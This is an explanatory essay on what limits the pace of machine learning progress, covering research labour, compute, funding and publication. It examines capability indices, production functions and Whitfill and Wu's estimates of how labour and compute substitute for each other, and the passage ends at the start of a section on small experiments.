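# What constrains the pace of machine learning progress: talent, compute, funding and publication

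## The inputs to machine learning research and how its pace is measured

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The result is a model, a very large formula whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine its output. Chatbots, translation systems and programs that write software all use such models. Progress means that new models do things earlier ones could not, or do the same things at lower cost. Its pace depends on researchers, their computing power, the money that pays for both, and how freely research groups share their findings. Any of these can limit what the others achieve. The binding constraint is the one that would speed progress most if a little more of it were available at its current price.

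### People, chips, money, openness and data

Research labour is the thinking, coding and judgement that go into research. Until recently only people supplied it, but part of it now comes from AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and running code. At OpenAI, agents logged 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour by late summer 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). An agent's workday measures running time, so agents did not necessarily do three times as much useful research as people.

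Compute, or computing power, comes from specialised chips in data centres. Most of it goes into training runs, in which the chips repeatedly pass examples through a model, compare its output with the desired one and adjust its parameters slightly to reduce the error. A large run can occupy thousands of chips for months. An experiment is usually a much smaller training run that tests an idea. A researcher changes one thing, such as the mix of training text, then trains one model with the change and one without it, and compares the two. Companies test ideas that work at small scale in larger trials before using them in an expensive run.

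Compute has three uses. Experiment compute is used for trials that do not directly produce a released model, and training compute is used for the final training run of a released model. Inference compute runs models after training, either for customers or as research agents. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and experiments took the rest. The paper also reports similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. The cost of a model's final training run is therefore a poor guide to its total development cost. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to inference.

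Funding pays for salaries and chips, so its effect on research depends on whether researchers and chips are available. Capable models then earn revenue and attract investors, who pay for more chips. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* gives the company's own figures. Computing capacity was 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and a projected 1.9 in 2025, while revenue was $2 billion, $6 billion and an expected $20 billion or more in the same years. OpenAI reads this as evidence that compute drives revenue. However, revenue also buys compute, and the company published the figures while it was raising money, so they don't establish which caused the other.

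Openness is the extent to which groups publish their methods, code and models. It differs from the other inputs because any number of groups can use a published method at once, whereas a chip running one group's job is unavailable to everyone else. The standard example is the Transformer, a model design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI calculated in 2020 that it surpassed an earlier design at English-to-French translation with 61 times less training compute. Every group that read the paper could get this saving without paying for the research behind it, a benefit economists call a spillover.

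Several studies add data as a fifth input. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists it beside coding agents, human labour and compute. Data is hard to separate from the other inputs because companies pay for it and researchers spend much of their time cleaning it. Cunningham and colleagues also record a dispute about its role. Beren Millidge holds that most apparent improvement in algorithms is really improvement in data, while other researchers find that better algorithms mostly get more out of the same amount of data. If those researchers are right, a shortage of data is less of a threat to progress.

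Cunningham and colleagues model how these parts feed into one another. Research labour, experiment compute and inference compute together produce better algorithms, meaning better training methods. Those algorithms, together with training compute and data, produce more capable models. These models bring in money, which pays for more compute and data, and they also take over some of the research labour.

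### Measures of pace

The oldest measure is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a task once took 100 units of compute and now takes 25, efficiency has risen fourfold. Hernandez and Brown used the performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, as their fixed level and found that the compute needed to match it fell 44-fold over the period they studied, halving every 16 months. For language models, recent estimates of the efficiency gain range from about 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Hernandez and Brown's method counts only the final training run, so it doesn't distinguish a technique that took hundreds of failed experiments to find from one that took three. It also can't measure the first appearance of an ability, because there is no earlier compute figure to compare with.

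Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer that uses ten times as many chip-hours, with methods four times as efficient, has 40 times the effective compute. This puts both sources of progress on one scale, but multiplying them assumes that a better method helps equally at every model size. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many improvements help mainly in large models. No one can observe efficiency directly across the whole field, so researchers usually estimate how much of the gain in capability comes from growth in training compute and attribute the rest to algorithms. That remainder can also include gains from better data.

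A third approach is to score the models instead of measuring the inputs. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and a good one is useful for only a few years before the best models answer nearly everything correctly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, devised a way to combine many benchmarks into one scale, which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes as the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index includes 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI also discloses there that Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose models it ranks, funded the paper.

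The method comes from educational testing, where examiners must compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast scores climb around that point. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a steep slope, a rise from 140 to 150 on the index takes the expected score from 25% to 72%. On WeirdML, which is equally difficult but has a shallow slope, the same rise takes it from 39% to 59%. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) is at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) is at 150.

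### The index's trend and its limits

Using data as of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. That was when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. Models without this feature had improved by 6 points a year. Each rate is the slope of a straight line through the models that held the record in their group on release, 13 with reasoning and 10 without. Some of the scores behind the two lines are these:

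| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| o1 (reasoning) | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed by definition |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (reasoning) | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 (reasoning) | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

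The size of a point is arbitrary, so the figure of 14 is useful mainly in comparison with 6. As a rough guide, Epoch AI noted that when the index began, 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. At that rate, 14 points a year would be nearly three doublings a year.

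Newer results lie above the September line. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Extending the line to that week gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval whose upper end is about 174. One model at the edge of the interval is weak evidence of a new slope, especially since Epoch AI refits every score when new results arrive. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays a stronger finding from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Counting unreleased models, capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That finding covers only one company, and the public index can reflect such gains only after the models are released.

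The index does not show why scores rose. Epoch AI calculates it from benchmark results alone, without data on compute, staff, spending or release dates, so a jump caused by more chips looks the same as one caused by a better idea. A comparison with pretraining loss suggests how much this matters. Pretraining loss is the error a model makes in predicting text after the first and largest stage of training, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies compare their models on it. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure. On the index, GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher. In his view, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models came from later stages of training and from reasoning, which pretraining loss does not capture.

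Benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts based on benchmarks badly overstate what AI does in real, untidy research, and he cites internal data from OpenAI and Google. His objection applies more to treating a score as an amount of useful work than to comparing the rate of improvement in different periods, unless the gap between tests and work is widening, which he says it is. Developers can also tune models to well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI concedes that this inflates some scores, and suspects that developers of freely downloadable models do it more.

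### Past contribution, scarcity and the next dollar

People who ask what limits progress may be asking which input contributed most in the past, which is scarce or expensive, or which would speed progress most if there were more of it now. Only the last question is about the binding constraint, but people often answer it with evidence about the other two.

A hypothetical lab shows how much the answers can differ. It has four engineers, each of whom can set up and interpret five experiments a week, and each experiment uses two chips for a week. Two years ago the lab had ten chips, so it ran five experiments a week while the engineers waited for chips. It now rents 100 chips and runs 20 experiments a week, the most its engineers can manage. Those experiments use 40 chips, so the other 60 are idle.

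One more engineer, at $250,000 a year, would add five experiments a week, while more chips would add none. A manager who looked at the lab's history or its budget would still buy chips. Chips account for the whole rise from five experiments to 20, since the staff never changed, and they are also the larger expense: 100 chips at $20,000 a year each cost $2 million, against $1 million for the four engineers. Hiring would increase the number of experiments until the lab had ten engineers, who would keep all 100 chips busy. Beyond that, the lab would need more chips to run more experiments.

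Real laboratories seldom change one input at a time. OpenAI reported that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. According to Help Net Security, the company said the rise coincided with wider use of its coding agent and with more compute. Because both inputs grew together, the figure alone cannot be used to tell how much each contributed.

An input's share of spending does not show whether it limits the pace of research. Economists often take that share as a sign of the input's importance, which is sound for a company that buys its inputs in the cheapest combination. In such a company, however, the last dollar spent on engineers yields as much as the last dollar spent on chips, so no single input is the constraint. An input becomes the constraint when something prevents spending from shifting toward it, such as hiring that takes months, a queue at the chip supplier,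 or a grant that pays for equipment but not salaries.

Even asking researchers directly may not show which input they need more of. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These answers show that the researchers place a high value on having agents at all, but not whether a few more agents would help more than a few more chips.

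### The field, the frontier lab and the academic project

The constraints also differ between a single lab and the whole field. A frontier lab, a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability, can speed up by hiring a rival's researchers or outbidding it for chips. The field still has the same researchers and chips, so it gains only if they achieve more at the new lab. For the field to get more compute, factories have to make more chips and power stations have to supply more electricity. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. They also report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, so other countries can face severe shortages even when the total is plentiful.

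An academic project may consist of a professor, two doctoral students and a fixed allotment of hours on a shared machine. Many such groups are compute-poor, with roughly a tenth or less of a leading company's computing power. They can't adjust their inputs in small steps, because students can't be added in fractions and a grant may forbid moving money from travel to chips. The index captures almost nothing of their pace, since it scores models and much of what universities produce is methods, proofs or explanations. Such work can still contribute to frontier research. Hernandez and Brown observed that academic groups often make notable progress with small amounts of compute, and that their most efficient methods are promising candidates for larger runs.

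Openness can have opposite effects on a single lab and on the wider field. A frontier lab that publishes a training method loses part of its lead, but other groups no longer have to run the experiments needed to find the method themselves.

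## Testing which input binds with a research production function

In the hypothetical lab with four engineers and 100 chips, the idle chips showed that engineers were the constraint. Most real labs keep both their staff and their chips busy, so an outsider can't find the constraint by looking for an idle input. Economists use a production function for this, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. Anyone who knew the formula for AI research could calculate what a little more labour or compute would add. So far no one has measured it well, and the main attempt produced two contradictory results.

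### From research effort to better algorithms

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI labs in this form:

Ȧ = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, and Ȧ (read "A-dot") is how fast it improves. F is research effort, which combines research labour and experiment compute. The number θ only converts units. The exponents λ and φ determine how much extra effort achieves.

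The exponent λ (lambda) describes the return to more effort at a given moment. Doubling effort doubles the improvement if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is 0.5, for instance because teams working side by side repeat each other's work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models developers who divide their compute between customers, capability research and safety research. It uses an exponent of one half for research compute, so a developer has to quadruple its research compute to double its pace at a given level of capability.

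The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage rate of improvement:

Ȧ / A = θ × A^(φ − 1) × F^λ

If φ is below 1, the same effort brings a smaller percentage gain each year, because the easy ideas have already been found. If φ is above 1, progress speeds up even when effort stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors that put φ well below 1, and studies of software and AI in which past discoveries alone were not enough to make progress accelerate.

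When φ is below 1, efficiency improves at a constant rate only if effort keeps growing. Specifically, λ times the growth rate of effort must equal (1 − φ) times the growth rate of efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues use this to measure the return to research, λ / (1 − φ), as the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. They assume that algorithmic efficiency, the number of researchers and experiment compute each tripled every year, so the return is 1. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft.

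If labour and compute both triple, effort triples no matter how much each contributes, so the trend cannot show which input mattered more. To find out, economists have to specify how labour and compute combine to make F.

### How labour and compute combine

Whitfill and Wu use a function with a constant elasticity of substitution, which economists abbreviate to CES:

F = [γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

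K is experiment compute and L is research labour, each measured relative to its starting amount so that both begin at 1. The weight γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute at that starting point. The elasticity of substitution σ (sigma) describes how easily one input replaces the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the form it approaches as σ nears 1, F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ), known as Cobb–Douglas.

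There are reasonable arguments for both high and low values of σ. Researchers with few chips can think harder about which experiments to run, or test an idea on a small model first. If these methods work well, labour and compute are substitutes and σ is above 1. But a lab eventually has to test its ideas, and some tests need a lot of compute however carefully researchers plan them. If most progress depends on such tests, the inputs are complements and σ is below 1. When σ is 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, as in the hypothetical lab where every engineer needed ten chips.

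This number matters a great deal. Suppose, for example, that γ is 0.6 and a lab multiplies its research labour by ten while its compute stays the same.

If σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is −1, and ten to the power −1 is 0.1. The bracket is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.64. The outer exponent is also −1, so effort is 1/0.64, or 1.56 times its starting level. More labour shrinks the second term further, but the 0.6 remains, so even unlimited labour can't raise effort above 1/0.6, or 1.67 times its starting level.

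If σ is 1, effort rises by a factor of 10^0.4, or 2.5. If σ is 2.58, the inner exponent is 0.61, and 10^0.61 is 4.1. The bracket is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 4.1, or 2.24. Raising this to the outer exponent of 1.63 gives a 3.7-fold rise in effort.

| σ | Effort with ten times the labour | Effort with ten times the compute | Gain from a further 1% of labour, once labour is tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 3.7 | 5.6 | 0.73% |
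| 1 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0.40% |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.2 | 0.06% |

At the starting point, 1% more labour adds 0.4% to effort in all three cases. The elasticity of substitution therefore determines how quickly the constraint shifts when one input grows faster than the other, but not which input binds today. In the last row, a lab with ten times its starting labour gains almost nothing from hiring more people, so nearly all further progress has to come from compute.

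These figures are for effort, and the pace of progress rises by less than effort does if λ is below 1. If λ is 0.5, ten times the labour would raise the pace by factors of 1.9, 1.6 and 1.25 respectively.

### What a lab's budget reveals

Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab buys its inputs in the cheapest combination, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity, the percentage by which research effort would rise with 1% more of that input. Outsiders can't observe the elasticity of compute directly, but under this assumption they can estimate it from a lab's budget, which is sometimes visible.

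Suppose a lab spends $6 million a year on experiment compute and $4 million on research labour. If it minimises its costs, the last dollar spent on compute adds as much research effort as the last dollar spent on labour, since otherwise the lab could gain by moving a dollar from one to the other.

One percent more compute costs this lab $60,000, and one percent more labour costs $40,000. Since an extra dollar adds the same effort whichever input it buys, the extra compute adds 1.5 times as much effort as the extra labour. The CES function here has constant returns to scale, meaning that 1% more of both inputs adds 1% to effort, so the two gains must sum to 1%. Compute therefore adds 0.6% and labour 0.4%, the same as their shares of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues point out that assuming constant returns doesn't restrict the model, because the exponent λ accounts for any diminishing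 returns to effort as a whole.

The rule gives rough weights for one frontier lab. Whitfill cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. That makes compute's share 59%, close to the 0.6 in the example. In research and development generally, labour has the larger share. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses American data in which labour makes up about 70% of spending, and so sets labour's elasticity at 0.7.

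However, the cost-share rule cannot identify the binding constraint, because it assumes there isn't one. The gain from spending another dollar on an input is proportional to the input's elasticity divided by its share of spending. In the hypothetical lab, 1% more engineers would have produced 1% more experiments, although engineers took only a third of the budget. The ratio was 3 for engineers and 0 for chips. A lab that minimises its costs has a ratio of 1 for every input, and anyone who uses spending shares as elasticities assumes this without testing it.

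The rule also gives wrong elasticities when something stops a lab from buying what it wants. Suppose the lab with the $10 million budget wants more chips at the current price but its supplier has none, and the last dollar spent on chips yields twice as much as the last dollar spent on staff. Compute's elasticity is then (0.6 × 2) / (0.6 × 2 + 0.4), or 0.75, although its share is still 0.6. The share understates the importance of whichever input is scarce. If the lab instead can't hire enough staff, and the last dollar spent on staff yields three times as much as the last dollar spent on chips, labour's elasticity is 0.67, although its share is only 0.4.

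Managers can also be wrong about what their inputs achieve. Cunningham and colleagues argue that spending shares are still informative because they reflect what the firm believes. This is reasonable if managers are free to act on their beliefs, but a manager whose chip supplier has sold out already knows that chips are worth more than the budget suggests. University groups fit the assumption even less well, because their budgets often reflect grant rules, so their spending shares are weak evidence of what they need or believe.

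### Estimates from four labs

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ to find out whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips. They used data from 2014 to 2024 and assumed that people still did all the research in those years. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, with one observation for each company and year. There are 27 observations in the tables, but the periods listed in the text add up to 25. The results are not direct evidence about universities or the field as a whole.

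The method relies on how a cost-minimising lab reacts to prices. Let w be the cost of an employee and r the cost of a unit of compute. In the cheapest mix, the extra effort from one more employee, divided by the extra effort from one more unit of compute, equals w/r. For the CES function this condition becomes, after taking logarithms:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

If labour becomes twice as expensive relative to compute, the lab will want six times as much compute per employee with a σ of 2.58, but only 1.4 times as much with a σ of 0.5. So Whitfill and Wu used a regression to find the line that best fits the observations, and took its slope as their estimate of σ. They gave each company its own constant so that permanent differences between companies would not affect the slope.

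Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from other staff. Financial statements gave reliable wages for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For the remaining years and companies, they estimated wages from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They based the price of compute on rental rates for the chips they guessed each company was using each year.

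The slope was 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. But Whitfill and Wu doubted that raw compute was the right input to measure. A bigger leading model may need bigger experiments, because an idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one. They therefore ran a second regression in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can afford:

E = x × research compute / training compute

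If a lab has as much compute for research as for its main training run, it can run one full-size experiment. The number x is how many times smaller an experiment can be while teaching researchers as much. If a thousandth of the size is enough, x is 1,000. In the regression, this change amounts to adding training compute as a control variable, which compares observations as if training compute were equal. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the statistical error is large enough that the true value could be zero. By this estimate, labour and near-frontier experiments are close to perfect complements, so hiring without more compute would achieve almost nothing.

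Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different samples and methods. The standard errors, a measure of statistical uncertainty, are in brackets:

| Sample or method | Firm-years | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
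| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices recalculated | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The last row addresses the possibility that some other change, such as better research tools, raised both wages and the use of compute. When Whitfill and Wu used only the price variation that follows skilled wages in each company's location, which such a change should not affect, the results barely changed.

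Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. This is fair for near-frontier experiments, but the estimates for raw compute are less stable. From 2020 onwards, the error is wide enough to include values below 1, and with recalculated compute prices the estimate itself is 0.89, which would make labour and compute mild complements.

### Why the definition of the input reverses the result

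Over these years compute became much cheaper relative to staff, yet labs spent a growing share of their budgets on it. Economists can interpret this in two ways, depending on what they think the labs were buying.

Suppose the price of compute falls by three quarters over several years while wages stay the same. A lab doubles its staff, and both its research compute and its largest training run grow 72-fold. Its spending on compute rises 18-fold, and spending on staff doubles.

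If the input is raw compute, its price relative to labour fell by a factor of four, and the lab responded by using 36 times as much of it per employee. Four to the power 2.58 is about 36, so σ is 2.58. The lab shifted its spending toward compute as compute became cheaper, as buyers do when one input can replace the other.

If the input is near-frontier experiments, each one now needs 72 times as much compute at a quarter of the price, so it costs 18 times as much. The lab can still afford the same number of experiments, but with twice the staff, that is half as many per employee. An 18-fold rise in relative price has only halved the quantity per employee, which gives a σ of about 0.24. The lab is now spending more of its budget on experiments even though they have become more expensive, as a buyer does when it can't do without an input.

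The right reading depends on how large an experiment must be for researchers to learn something about a leading model from it. The evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in large models favours the second reading. Researchers commonly test ideas at small scale first, which favours the first reading as long as those tests reliably predict results in large models. Whitfill and Wu treat x as constant, but if prediction has also improved over time, x has risen and near-frontier experiments have come to need less compute than the second regression implies.

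### What the research compute figures can support

More seriously, neither regression uses measured research compute. Whitfill and Wu took the training compute of each company's models from Epoch AI's database and divided it by three, because The Information had reported that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024. They applied this ratio to all four companies in every year, and call the result the coarsest of their variables. The ratio also fits poorly with the estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which would mean nine units of experiments for every unit of final training. The sources probably define research and training compute differently.

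A wrong ratio does not affect the first estimate if it is wrong by the same factor every year. For example, if true research compute was always 27 times the assumed figure, correcting it would add 3.3 to the logarithm of every observation. The fitted line would move up, but its slope, which is the estimate of σ, would stay the same. The factor can differ between companies because each one has its own constant.

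The estimate is biased if the ratio of research compute to training compute changes over time. In the example where training compute grew 72-fold, suppose research compute grew 144-fold, or twice as much. Compute per employee then rose 72-fold and σ is 3.1. If research compute grew only 36-fold, σ is 2.1. Research compute would have had to fall ninefold relative to training compute to bring σ down to 1 in this example. Moderate drift in the ratio would therefore not turn substitutes into complements.

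The first estimate has a different weakness. Because research compute is always a third of training compute, the regression in effect compares *training* compute per employee with relative prices. Labs enlarged their training runs because larger models performed better, which is not evidence that they were replacing researchers with experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the growth of training compute explains much of the variation in their data.

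The fixed ratio does more damage to the second estimate. The quantity that regression tries to explain is the logarithm of research compute per employee, which can be written as:

ln(training compute) − ln(3) − ln(headcount)

The logarithm of training compute appears on both sides of the equation. Moving it all to the explanatory side changes only its own coefficient and leaves headcount, with a minus sign, as the quantity to explain. Regressing headcount alone on the same explanatory variables would therefore give exactly the same estimate of σ.

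The second estimate rests on headcount alone. It measures whether labs employed fewer people when labour became more expensive relative to compute, after allowing for the size of their training runs. They did not, and the finding that labour and experiments are complements is based entirely on this result. The number of near-frontier experiments, the input under study, is fixed at x/3 throughout the data. Whitfill and Wu warn in a footnote that their estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second regression, so explaining 98% of the variation is not a sign of a good model.

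Headcount is weak evidence for such a conclusion because the PitchBook figures include sales and operations staff. They track research labour only if researchers remain a constant share of employees, and that share falls when a lab hires a sales force after launching a popular product.

Errors in the training compute figures also bias the estimate of σ downwards, and could bring it close to zero even if labour and compute were good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu had to use estimates for many models, and repeated the previous year's figure when a company released no major model. Any error appears in both the dependent variable and the control variable, which makes training compute look more closely tied to research compute per employee than it is. Training compute and the relative price of labour rose together over the decade, so the regression attributes part of the effect of prices to training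 compute.

The same bias weakens Whitfill and Wu's argument against their first estimate. They reason that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not change the slope, but the slope changes completely. With errors of this kind, adding training compute could change the slope a great deal even if raw compute were the right input.

Finally, both estimates depend on the assumption that labs buy the cheapest mix at market prices. Headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024. At that speed, finding and training people may cost far more than the wage data show. Large buyers of chips may also get discounts that rental rates don't reflect. In reply to criticism, Whitfill agreed that such costs would bias the estimate if they changed over time, and suggested adding the previous year's headcount as a control.

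The paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the pair's findings inconclusive. That is right. The two numbers can't be averaged into a moderate value, because they answer different questions and both rest on an unmeasured figure for research compute. Later work has not resolved the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that experiment compute is a strong complement to labour, and leaves a full account of compute's roles to future research.

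Evidence from outside the frontier labs is of limited help. Jerbashian, in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, found across a group of European countries that information technology and intellectual property together are substitutes for labour, while traditional capital is a complement. Those results describe whole economies, in which computers often take over clerks' tasks, whereas AI researchers use chips to test their ideas.

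*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) avoids the assumption about cheapest mixes by estimating a production function from research output. Its data cover published papers on two computer vision tasks, including the compute used and a measure of the authors' skill. It found evidence that deep learning raises the elasticity of research output with respect to capital, meaning equipment such as computers. This method is more direct, but it needs published results and compute figures, which frontier labs now seldom provide.

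### More direct tests

Labs could remove some of these problems by publishing records they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for spending on experiment compute over time, and for staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers and senior staff from junior staff. These figures would replace the assumed third and the total headcount. They would still show only what labs bought, and labs whose chips were rationed could not buy as many as they wanted.

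Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment in which labs give teams randomised amounts of labour and experiment compute. In a simple version, a lab could randomly divide comparable teams into four groups that get their usual resources, twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. After some months, the lab would measure how much each team had improved its part of the training process. Because the lab assigns resources at random, the result wouldn't depend on managers' beliefs, market prices or the cheapest mix.

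Such a trial would be expensive, as Cunningham and colleagues concede. It would also measure the effect on a team, which may differ from the effect on the whole lab. Teams share code and findings, so a team without extra chips could benefit from another team's experiments, and the trial would then underestimate the effect of the extra chips. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people. Its results would apply to human researchers only if AI agents and people need similar amounts of compute for their work.

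The cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with (A) twice the researchers and the same compute, (B) twice the compute and the same researchers, and (C) twice of both. If λ is 1 and γ is 0.6, a manager who judged perfectly would give these answers:

| σ | A: twice the researchers | B: twice the compute | A × B | C: twice of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
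| 2.58 | 1.37 | 1.57 | 2.15 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 1.52 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.43 | 1.79 | 2.00 |

For any values of γ and λ, the inputs are complements if the product of the first two answers is smaller than the third, and substitutes if it is larger. But the differences are small, and few managers could say with confidence whether doubling their staff would bring 25% or 37% more progress. Asking about a tenfold increase in researchers would separate the cases far better, since the answers would range from 1.56 to 3.7, but hardly any manager has seen such a change.

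The survey is better suited to finding the binding constraint. A lab can compare the gain from doubling each input with the cost of doing so. If doubling the number of researchers would bring 30% more progress for $4 million, and doubling compute would bring the same gain for $6 million, labour is the better purchase. This comparison doesn't require knowing σ or assuming that the lab already spends its money well.

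One published experiment comes close to holding compute fixed while varying the labour. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 24 human experts and several AI models eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. Each participant decided which experiments to run, and the same AI agent then wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use at most 40 hours on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared the compute each model needed to reach a given score with the compute needed in the best human attempt at that task.

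The best humans needed 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Better choices of experiment can therefore replace a substantial amount of compute, at least in tasks that fit on one chip and give quick feedback. This supports the argument for substitution, although it concerns the quality of labour rather than its quantity.

A large saving in compute can also come from a small gain in final results. If scores barely rise in the last 20 hours of an attempt, a participant who does slightly better can reach that attempt's final score many hours earlier. Jaffe and Sherburn found that leading models' compute savings have grown much faster than their final scores since December 2025.

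Their experiment does not yield a value of σ, because every participant had the same compute budget. Running the same tasks with 10, 40 and 160 hours of chip time, and with one researcher or several, would show whether extra labour helps more when compute is plentiful. A university could afford to do this, but only a frontier lab could repeat it with experiments close to the size of its leading models, the scale at which Whitfill and Wu's two readings differ.

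## How computing power produces progress

Extra compute can speed up progress by allowing larger training runs, which produce better models with existing methods, or more experiments, which help researchers find better methods. It is hard to say how much progress comes from each, because some of the most important methods save little compute in small models but a great deal in large ones.

### Larger training runs

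A larger run trains a model with more parameters, or on more text, or both. Researchers predict the benefit with a scaling law, a formula they fit to the results of many runs of different sizes. The usual form is:

L = L₀ + a / N^α + b / D^β

L is the loss, or the model's error in predicting text. N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and a, b, α and β are constants. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink and the loss approaches L₀, the error that no amount of compute would remove. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text.

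Returns to compute diminish quickly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models and found a scaling exponent of 0.093, so ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the loss above the irreducible level, L₀. Steady progress from larger runs therefore requires multiplying compute repeatedly.

A modest fall in loss can still make a large difference to what a model can do. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models within two freely downloadable families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ greatly in training compute but hardly at all in training methods. The time horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, over about four orders of magnitude. Once the researchers allowed for the families' different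 starting levels, a single slope for both explained 91% of the remaining variation.

The line flattened somewhat at the top, partly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left its largest model with too little text per parameter. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. This is good evidence that compute raises capability even when methods stay the same, but it comes from only two model families, and the researchers inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks.

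### Why small experiments are not enough

Small experiments are cheap, but a method's benefit can change with the size of the model.

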